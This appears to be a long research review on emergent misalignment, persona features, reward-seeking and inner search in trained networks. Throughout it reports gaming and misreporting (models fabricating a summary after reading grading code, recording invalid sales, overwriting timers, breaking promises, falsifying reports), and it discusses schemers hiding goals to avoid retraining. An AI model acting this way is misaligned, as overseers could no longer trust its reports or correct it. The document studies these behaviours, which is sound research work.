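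The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm or satire. Reasoning models that the team had rewarded for wrong answers sometimes wrote about taking on a "bad boy persona" before they replied.

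Chen and colleagues found directions for character traits by a simpler method, which they called persona vectors. They had a model answer questions with a trait and without it, and took the difference in average activations:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

Adding v to the activations strengthens the trait. But adding v during fine-tuning makes the model learn the trait less strongly, because the weights no longer have to change to produce it.

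*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features in four open-weight models back to their likely origins. Adding a single feature could make up to 62% of a model's answers misaligned. A search of a million web documents for text that matched the features turned up stories about villains and domination. We'd expect this if the models learned the character from human writing in pre-training.

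These results don't show that fine-tuning installs one evil character. Insecure code tended to produce talk of control and privacy violations, while bad advice led to more bad advice, and none of the models' behaviour patterns matched any single feature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models and 13 training sets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment differed widely in what they did wrong.

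The most direct test of whether the character has to be there comes from Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same answers to read twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was reckless and once that the speaker was careful. The differences in activations gave a few directions V that existed before any bad training. Nadaf then removed them at every step of the fine-tuning:

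h′ = h − VVᵀh

Removing the directions reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so this result supports the persona account less strongly than it seems to. The removal may have blocked learning altogether instead of keeping it narrow. In this model, code that the user had asked for led to at least as many misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0%) as code with hidden flaws (1.8 to 5.2%), so the contrast that made the original result striking doesn't appear in every model.

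### Asking for the bad behaviour

In GPT-4o, whether fine-tuning on insecure code led to bad conduct depended almost entirely on the user's reason for wanting the code. Tan and colleagues turned this into a method called inoculation prompting. They added to each fine-tuning example an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then tested the model without the instruction. They compared four additions to the insecure-code data.

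| Added to every training example | Broad misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | Greatly reduced |
| A description of a helpful assistant whose code often has subtle errors | Greatly reduced |
| A similar description that leaves out the errors | Not reduced |
| A meaningless string | Not reduced |

The persona account explains this by treating each training example as evidence about the assistant's character. A malicious assistant is far more likely than a helpful one to write flawed code when nobody asked for flaws. If the prompt asks for them, a helpful assistant might supply them too, so the example reveals little about the assistant's character.

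Tan and colleagues explain inoculation in terms of surprise. When a model gives the right token a probability p, the training signal that raises that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. If the instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, the signal shrinks from 0.99 to 0.1. But inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so they had learned a good deal from the data. Malice seems to be the only thing the instruction kept them from learning.

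Some details fit neither version. Instructions that mention "malice" worked better than ones that mention only "evil", and nobody knows why.

### Misalignment that returns in familiar contexts

Experiments with mixed training data give the interpolation framing more support. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was told to format its answers to the same questions as Python strings, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under that instruction was still 22.3%.

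They also trained models on recipes that included poison only if the dish contained fish or other seafood. When a fifth of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave harmless answers to a user who said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Similarity to the training data predicts quite well where the misalignment appears, but not what the model does there. A model fine-tuned only on recipes suggested stealing cargo from ships as a way to make money in the maritime industry. That suggestion doesn't resemble a recipe, but it is something a villain might think of. Dubiński and colleagues describe such models as having conditional personas.

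Evans attributes the difference between pure and mixed data to the lack of good behaviour in pure data, which means nothing in the training discourages the model from being bad everywhere. With mixed data, the model can lower its loss by learning when to be bad. If this is right, how far bad behaviour spreads depends on what else is in the data, so we can't predict it from a framing that ignores the rest of the data.

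This also makes some fixes look more effective than they are. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code removed GPT-4o's misalignment on their test questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained an insecure-code model on 10,000 helpful conversations, it still gave misaligned answers to prompts that looked like code. Inoculated models can also become misaligned again when given an instruction similar to the one used in training, even if it has the opposite meaning.

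### Is it easier to be bad in general?

Turner, Soligo and colleagues explain the result in terms of loss and stability rather than characters. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes their finding that fine-tuning on different kinds of bad data leads to a shared direction inside the model that represents general misalignment. This general solution reaches a lower loss than one that confines the bad behaviour to the training topic, and it is more stable, meaning that small changes to the weights disturb it less. The researchers got a narrowly bad model only by penalizing changes in its answers on other topics. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes the broad change as "the easier solution".

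This is the compression framing's prediction plus a measurement. Without the measurement, one could argue either way. "Be malicious" is shorter than "be malicious when someone asks for Python", but "stay as you are, except in Python" is also short and seems a much smaller change to a helpful assistant. The interviewer from 80,000 Hours made roughly this objection. Evans replied that the simplicity of the character is what matters. Hardly anyone in the pre-training text is kind and honest about everything except Python, so a model needs extra detail to represent such a person.

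On that reply, the two accounts don't conflict. Ease of learning explains why training finds the broad solution, and the characters learned in pre-training explain why that solution is easy to learn. The accounts would conflict only if general badness were easy to learn for a reason unrelated to characters, such as how the network happens to share its weights between topics.

Nadaf tried to test the persona account against a view of this second kind, on which the broad misalignment is just a by-product of many small weight changes, by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four topics instead of one. This should dilute any by-products, but it should strengthen a persona effect, because bad data on several topics is better evidence that its writer is bad in general. Broad misalignment increased, but an account based on ease of learning also predicts this, because four separate exceptions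 are harder to learn than one general change.

A better experiment would use invented characters, so that researchers control which traits go together. Tan and colleagues have already taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. Researchers could teach some models that Alice writes in capitals and always recommends trains, and teach others the same two habits equally often but split between different characters. They could then fine-tune all the models to write in capitals, without naming anyone, and count how often they recommend trains.

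The persona account predicts more trains only where Alice had both habits. The researchers would also measure, in each model, how much harder it is to learn capitals alone than capitals and trains together. If that difference appeared only in the models that knew Alice, the character would explain why learning both is easier. If training on capitals also produced trains in both groups, the explanation would not need characters. Domingues and colleagues note that nobody can yet test the existing explanations against each other, because the evidence for each comes from different models, data and training methods.

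### Changing what models read about AI

If fine-tuning selects from characters that pre-training supplied, changing the pre-training text should change the result. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They then asked the models questions that offered two actions, one of them misaligned but useful for goals such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The added documents about AI covered the situations in only some of the questions.

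| Pre-training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the good examples lasted through post-training. With a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The bad examples had a smaller effect that didn't last, and after post-training the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one. The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run for each kind of text.

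Tice and colleagues also tested whether reading about well-behaved AIs protects a model against emergent misalignment, and found that it didn't. At first sight this counts against the persona account, since a model that starts with a better idea of what AIs are like should be harder to corrupt. The arithmetic of evidence suggests otherwise. Suppose each example of insecure code makes a malicious character just 1% more likely relative to a helpful one. After 6,000 independent examples, the odds have changed by a factor of

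1.01⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁶

A head start of a thousand to one, or even a million to one, would make no difference.

By the same arithmetic, though, the fine-tuned GPT-4o should have been malicious almost all the time, but it gave misaligned answers to only 20% of the selected questions. Evans describes the model as a mixture in which the old helpful persona still answers most of the time. Gradient descent evidently doesn't follow Bayes' rule in weighting evidence, so the persona account predicts the direction of the change from fine-tuning better than its size.

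## Reward: does training on reward produce a system that seeks reward?

Fine-tuning on bad examples shows a model what to write, whereas reward training only scores what the model writes, which can make it seem that the model comes to want high scores. A standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describes reinforcement learning, the general name for training on reward, as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This describes the problem the training is meant to solve, but it can easily lead readers to claim that the trained system wants reward.

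If training on reward produced a capable system that wanted reward above all else, that system would have a reason to seize whatever records its score and to stop people from interfering. In 2022, some prominent writers on AI risk predicted disaster on roughly this basis. Alex Turner thought they were treating it as true by definition that a system trained on reward would seek it.

### What reward does to the weights

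In the simplest kind of reward training, each update moves the weights by ηR(y)∇log p(y | x; θ), so the reward R determines how far they move. Suppose a robot either puts a piece of trash in the bin or ignores it, and a single weight z sets the probability of binning it at p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The gradient of log p is then 1 − p. After the robot bins some trash, the update is

z ← z + ηR(1 − p)

If p starts at 20% and η is 0.5, a reward of 1 raises p to 27% and a reward of 3 raises it to 45%. Both rewards make the robot more likely to bin trash, but nothing in z represents the reward or a desire for it.

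A large network could represent both, but the update doesn't guarantee that it will. For one thing, training can reinforce only what the system does. Suppose the robot could press a button that gives it an enormous reward, but has only a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing it in each episode. Over a million episodes, the chance that it presses the button at all is about 0.1%, and if it never does, the size of the reward has no effect on training.

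The robot also gets the same score whether it bins the trash because it noticed trash or because it expected a reward for binning it. The update strengthens whatever computation led to the action.

### Turner's argument and Gwern's reply

Turner's 2022 argument was about training methods of this kind. A robot that is rewarded for binning trash will develop habits and aims that involve trash. Later it may become clever enough to understand that a button delivers its rewards. If it pressed the button itself, the reward would reinforce button-pressing and it would end up binning less trash, so a robot that cares about trash has a reason to leave the button alone.

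Turner added that training for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward, such as trash being in the bin. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people's main aims are different. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but only if it tries every action in every situation, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner still expected intelligent systems to care about reward a little.

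The writer Gwern replied that a training method can produce a system that pursues reward even if the method itself involves no such pursuit. In a task with two levers, where only the left one usually gives a reward, a simple network without memory learns to pull the left lever. If the levers then swap roles, it keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly reverses the habit.

Now train a network that can see its own past rewards, and swap the levers from time to time. After training, freeze its weights and swap the levers again. This network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then changes to the other one without any further training. To see why, suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the odds are 1,000 to 1 against a recent swap. A pull that pays nothing is four times as likely if the levers have swapped. After five such pulls in a row, the odds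 in favour of a swap are

4⁵ / 1,000 ≈ 1

and changing levers becomes the better bet. A network that has learned to act on this calculation is tracking reward, although an ordinary update produced it.

Gwern's example shows that we can't rule out reward-seeking by looking at the training rule. It doesn't show how common reward-seeking will be, because this network received its past rewards as input and needed them to do well. A language model usually gets its score only after it has finished, so it would have to work out what the grader rewards in some other way.

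Gwern and Turner both appeal to evolution, and their points are compatible. Gwern notes that evolution can't plan but produced people who can, while Turner notes that those people mostly plan for things other than genetic fitness.

A whole system can also optimize reward even if the network inside it doesn't. For example, a program that samples 100 answers from a network and returns the one that a reward model scores highest is optimizing that score.

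### Gaming the task and tampering with the reward

Many people took reports of "reward hacking" by language models as evidence against Turner's view. He replied in December 2025 that the term has covered two different things since an influential 2016 paper. One is reward optimization, in which a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake. It might do this by reward tampering, which means changing the reward mechanism, for example by rewriting its reward function to always return the largest possible number. The other is specification gaming, in which a system scores well through an unintended solution, such as hardcoding the answers to a test.

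Specification gaming is common. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models eight kinds of task that could be gamed. All the leading models they tested gamed most of these at least some of the time. In one task, a model had to summarize several articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of the missing article. In another, a model could reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales, such as someone else's.

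Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more training, which included reward training for reasoning. The second model gamed tasks more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since some of the original models couldn't get far enough into the harder tasks to game them.

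Training on reward probably makes models game tasks more often, but a model can game a task without thinking about reward. It might have learned to always submit something in the right format, or to skip any test that fails.

The boundary between gaming and tampering isn't always clear. One commenter described a model that was told to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer to return zero. Steven Byrnes classed this as gaming because the timer, like a camera, supplies information to the reward function and isn't part of it.

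Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude gradually towards altering its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, which is evidence against a strong drive to tamper in that model. The result is little evidence about whether a model might choose actions because they earn reward while leaving the reward mechanism alone, and Turner acknowledged that there was no experimental data on this.

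### What Turner withdrew and what he still predicts

Turner withdrew one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to begin early in reward training to become a system's main aim, and that systems wouldn't have learned about reward by then. But language models learn about reward, graders and reinforcement learning from text before their reward training begins. They can therefore produce thoughts about reward from the start, which training can reinforce.

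He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason. Another reason is that a model may have learned from its pre-training text that clever AIs try to get reward, and may act accordingly once it sees itself as a clever AI. He still predicts that reward training won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, somebody would have to publish a credible result about a system that meets three conditions:

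1. Given a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it takes the reward over 70% of the time, in a wide range of situations.
2. It learned this from standard reward training, without instructions to maximize reward or examples of doing so.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

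A second, stronger prediction would also require evidence that the behaviour came from reward training itself and not from stereotypes about AI in the training text. Finding the behaviour in a model trained on no text about AI would provide that evidence.

The third condition makes the prediction narrow. A model might do whatever it thought its grader wanted, against its developers' wishes, without ever tampering with the grader. Turner's prediction would still be correct, but the developers would have a serious problem.

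Whether training reinforces thoughts about reward should depend on whether they help. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model in which a system either reasons about its reward or relies on habits specific to each task. In simplified form, the share p of attempts that involve reasoning about reward changes at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)(s_R − s_H)

where s_R is the average score with such reasoning and s_H the average score with habits alone. If reasoning about reward scores better, its share grows, though slowly while it is rare. Both scores also improve with practice, so a habit that is quick to learn can win on a single task.

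In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what a grader rewards could be useful on every task, while a habit may help on only one. This assumes reward-seeking gives an average advantage and transfers between tasks at least as well as the habits do. Nobody has measured either in a large training run. General reasoning skills can also transfer well, so variety alone doesn't necessarily favour reward-seeking.

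### Models that write about their graders

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that during a stretch of reward training before any safety training, its o3 model had increasingly reasoned about how its work would be graded or monitored. The share of alignment tests in which it mentioned that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also wrote about reward more often and searched its files more often for a grader. The increase also appeared on a test where the length of the reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.

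*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a smaller test, in which the instructions asked for one kind of number and a hint indicated that a different kind would earn reward. The model followed the hint more often late in training than early. Late in training, it did so even when the hint was written in an obscure and extremely hard-to-read programming language. But it didn't follow the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so it wasn't just obeying any conspicuous hint.

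Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may not want reward for its own sake. Turner suggests that it may instead be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its training text, or seeking reward as a means to something else. A model may also act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, so researchers need to know what it would have done if it had believed something different.

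### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created that difference in belief. Their team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, defined reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They proceeded as follows:

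1. They chose a harmless feature of computer code, such as whether the model builds a list in a single expression or with a longer loop.
2. They generated thousands of fictional documents, including news articles and internal memos, in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one style and some other authority prefers the opposite. The other authority was users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented EU law.
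3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each used the feature.

Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards would have worked less well, because models often recognize such statements as a test. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so that the copies had no such behaviour to imitate.

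The documents describe a second authority because, in early experiments with only one, models took that authority's preference as a sign of what everyone wanted. A model that cared only about users could then have copied the grader's style because it believed users liked it too.

If G is the grader, D the other authority, f the feature and ¬f its opposite, the grader gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

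where R is how often a copy uses f. A model that ignores both authorities scores zero, and one that always sides with the grader scores 100 points. For their main comparison, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting. On that scale, a rise from 90% to 96% counts about as much as one from 50% to 73%, so a model that already uses a feature most of the time can still show a large gap.

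Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of o3, saved at different points in its reward training and without safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the grader gap rose during training against each of the three other authorities. When two of those three authorities conflicted in the documents, the gap between them changed much less. The rise in the grader gap was clear on short programming problems but uncertain on some other tasks, including a set of longer programming exercises.

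The comparison between the other authorities can't rule out that the later versions were simply better at remembering the documents. A model that gives equal weight to the preferences of users and OpenAI's leaders will show no gap between them, however well it remembers what each prefers.

The later version did mention the documents more often in its reasoning, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the answers in which the model had recalled the preferences correctly. The grader gap still rose. This is better evidence, but on the ten tasks added to the original four, the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early version's answers. Better recall probably explains some of the rise, but it's hard to say how much.

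### When the grader rewards dishonesty

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In some of the new documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. In others, the two were swapped. In the test, the model needed an editing tool to finish its task, but it could get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

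| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so telling it that the grader rewards finishing didn't make it more dishonest. It became much more honest when told that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, had similar results.

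A model that seeks reward could score very well on an honesty test because it predicts that honest answers will be rewarded. Training it on more such tests might only teach it where graders reward honesty.

These results are for versions of o3 without safety training. Safety training changed the released model. OpenAI found that in one falsification test, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% in the late version to 0.7% in the released model, and reasoning about oversight or reward fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. On an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had better motives in the falsification test or had stopped writing about the grader.

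### Checking the method on known cases

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified which authority each version had learned to please. On the other three kinds of task, it wrongly found that the user-pleasing version slightly preferred the grader to users. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the extra training may not have fully reversed this. The researchers also found that the user-pleasing version had learned its preference less well than the other two.

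They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to pass coding tests by editing the test files. After this training, the average grader gap on one coding feature was 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, up from 33, and 15 points for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, up from 2. The fictional documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

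The size of the effect may depend heavily on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that fine-tuned gpt-oss models generalize cheating from one coding problem to others much more readily than Qwen 3 models do. The jump from 33 to 86 points is good evidence that the method detects a real difference, but we can't reliably use its size to predict how much reward-seeking other models will show.

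### Does this refute Turner's prediction?

The experiment doesn't meet all of Turner's conditions. The training of o3 probably satisfies the second, since there is no report that anyone told the model to maximize reward or showed it how. But the experiment doesn't meet the third, because the researchers didn't measure attempts to influence the reward signal.

The first condition is closer to being met than it looks. The coding-style tests never made the model choose between reward and completing the task, since it could finish in either style, but the promise test did. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, so it usually gave up a task it could have finished. It seems to have chosen reward over completion, although a model that valued honesty would have done the same, and two tests don't cover the wide range of situations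 that Turner asks for.

The experiment is still evidence against treating Turner's 2022 argument as a reason not to worry about reward-seeking. It suggests that reward training can make a model prioritize its grader's preferences over its developers', at least in some coding tasks.

Observing that a model sides with the grader also gives no evidence about whether it wants reward for its own sake (a terminal motive) or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals (an instrumental motive), because either kind of model would do so. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that covers both motives. A model might also have learned to treat the grader's standard as the definition of doing the task well, without wanting anything more.

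In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one reader argued that a schemer wouldn't give itself away by acting on such an obvious hint, so o3 was probably close to a simple reward-seeker. The reply was that misbehaving in a toy test carries little risk for a schemer, because developers were unlikely to respond with retraining extensive enough to remove a hidden goal, and a schemer might know this. The model's reasoning was also too convoluted to settle the question.

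### Fitness-seekers

Even the phrase "wants reward" is imprecise. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* groups reward-seeking with other motives that would make a model do well in training and so survive it.

| Type | What it pursues |
|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | Whatever reinforces the current action |
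| Deployment influence seeker | Being the kind of model that developers keep and use |
| Schemer | Some further goal, for which it needs that influence |

The first two differ because many training methods reinforce an action at step t according to its return, which counts only rewards from that step on and gives later ones less weight:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose one action earns 5 points immediately, another earns 8 points two steps later, and the discount factor γ is 0.7. The returns are 5 and 0.49 × 8 = 3.92. A return-seeker takes the 5 points, while a model that seeks the highest total reward for the episode waits for the 8. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of an episode. If they don't discount it, every action in the episode has a return equal to that reward, and the two types of model behave identically.

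Redwood Research thinks a return-seeker might be less dangerous, because a model can hardly seize power with one action. An influence-seeker might be more dangerous, because it would give up reward now to stay in use. Schemers need the extra step of reasoning that doing well in training serves their further goal. Training never requires that step, so it might fade or never develop. Whether any of these models would pursue its aim by searching through possible plans is a separate question.

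An "honest test" could help separate pure episode-reward seekers from influence-seekers and schemers. Developers would truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside a sealed environment and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A pure episode-reward seeker should accept, because it doesn't care what happens afterwards. An influence-seeker or a schemer should refuse if it expects developers to withdraw a model that accepts. If models accepted such offers reliably, in many settings and after ordinary reward training, they would also come close to meeting Turner's conditions.

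The test works only if the model believes the offer, and by default it may not. Developers can learn from an honest test only while they don't train against it, because training the model to refuse may teach it to distrust such offers, or may favour an influence-seeker that passes the test for its own reasons.

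## Inner search: is a trained network itself an optimizer?

A robot that bins trash might have a learned response for every situation, or it might search, predicting where several possible actions would lead and choosing the best. Nobody could tell the two robots apart in familiar rooms, but in a strange room the one that searches could find a way to reach its aim that nobody trained it to use. Many arguments about AI risk assume that advanced systems will search in this way.

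*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the weights for a low loss. If gradient descent produces a network that runs its own search, that network is an inner optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. The inner objective is whatever worked well in training, so it may differ from the one the developers chose.

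A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer. Its designer searched for a good shape, and the cap itself searches for nothing. The example helps to separate three claims that people often run together:

- **Training optimized the network.** This is true of every trained network.
- **The network runs a search when people use it.** This depends on which algorithm training happened to find, and behaviour alone can't settle it.
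- **The network pursues one goal across many situations.** A network could do this by habit, and a network that searches might look for something different in every conversation.

Hubinger and colleagues are mainly worried about systems with a coherent but unsafe goal. They assume a system that searches will have a coherent goal, but acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

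### Why training might produce a search

Their main argument is about variety. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different way of acting. Training can supply P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. It can spend f(x) of these on building a search that contributes x bits in any situation, and divide the rest among habits for particular situations. Each situation then gets

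(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and building a search worth 20 bits takes 500 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, habits alone supply 100 bits for each kind, while the search and the remaining habits together supply only 70. With 100 kinds, habits alone supply 10 bits and the combination supplies 25. The combination supplies more once there are more than 25 kinds. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it explains why they expect more inner search in systems that have to cope with the real world.

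A search procedure can also be a short description of complicated behaviour. Listing every turn in a long maze takes many more bits than describing a general way to find a path. A preference for simple functions could therefore favour search even if training used only one maze. Learning to predict people may also lead to search, because people often plan, and a network might reuse the computation that predicts their plans to plan its own actions.

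Other considerations make inner search less likely. A network has limited computation for each output, which favours simple learned rules over search. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it may not reach a full search algorithm if a partial one doesn't improve performance. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, don't need search.

Hubinger and colleagues also made the testable guess that if an ordinary network could learn to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which follows branching sequences of moves.

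### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. The network can also choose each move by itself in a single pass, and when it plays this way it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied the network without the search program, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. Each solution begins with the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move.

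The network has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered version into the original. If the network's answer got much worse, the original activations for that square held information the answer depended on.

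The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

One connection, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, often carries information from this future square back to the square of the first move. Setting its value to zero lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A small classifier that read the activations predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random weights.

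To count as searching, the network would also have to compare different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues didn't test. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the alternative. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though they were weak at that distance. The mechanism varied between kinds of position. The part of the network that contains Jenner and colleagues' connection mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move.

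Even when the network looks ahead correctly, it may play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move each layer would choose and collected 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the final layer got wrong. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. In 87% of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

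Sandmann and colleagues then changed the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the look-ahead. This is probably part of the explanation, but the change must do something else too, because on a more general set of puzzles the altered network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before.

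The guess about chess has held up fairly well, since the network learns something like a search. But the search is shallow, and in thousands of positions it doesn't determine the move.

### Plans that researchers can change

In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward, without a built-in planning procedure or model of the game. They would count the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences and acted on them.

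For each square, the researchers could read two predictions from the activations: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The researchers then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long route to the solution, where the agent normally chose the short one. They added the vector for "never" to the activations of the short route's squares to block it, and added the vector for the right direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level the long way.

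| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the agent acts on its plans, but the evidence that it evaluates them is less direct. In some levels the agent planned a route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Its plans also improved when the researchers made it stand still for five steps before moving, as we'd expect if it were still searching. However, the experiments didn't identify an objective inside the network that scores the plans, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires.

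### Rhymes chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it can choose the last word of the second line before writing the rest of that line. A model that chose each word only when it got there might reach the end of the line with no sensible rhyme. When the researchers gave Claude a first line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

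When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line so that it led to "habit". When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied, so the model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some plans.

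Researchers have had mixed results with other models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) changed the rhyming features at the end of the first line in Qwen3 models. The larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme, but the words in between didn't clearly set it up.

*What's the plan?* (2026) describes a way to measure such preparation. Researchers steer a line towards an ending such as "trick", then have the model write the last word again. If the earlier words prepared for "trick", the model should write it more often than after lines steered towards a different rhyme.

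Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no sign of planning at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin injected a word there, it became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

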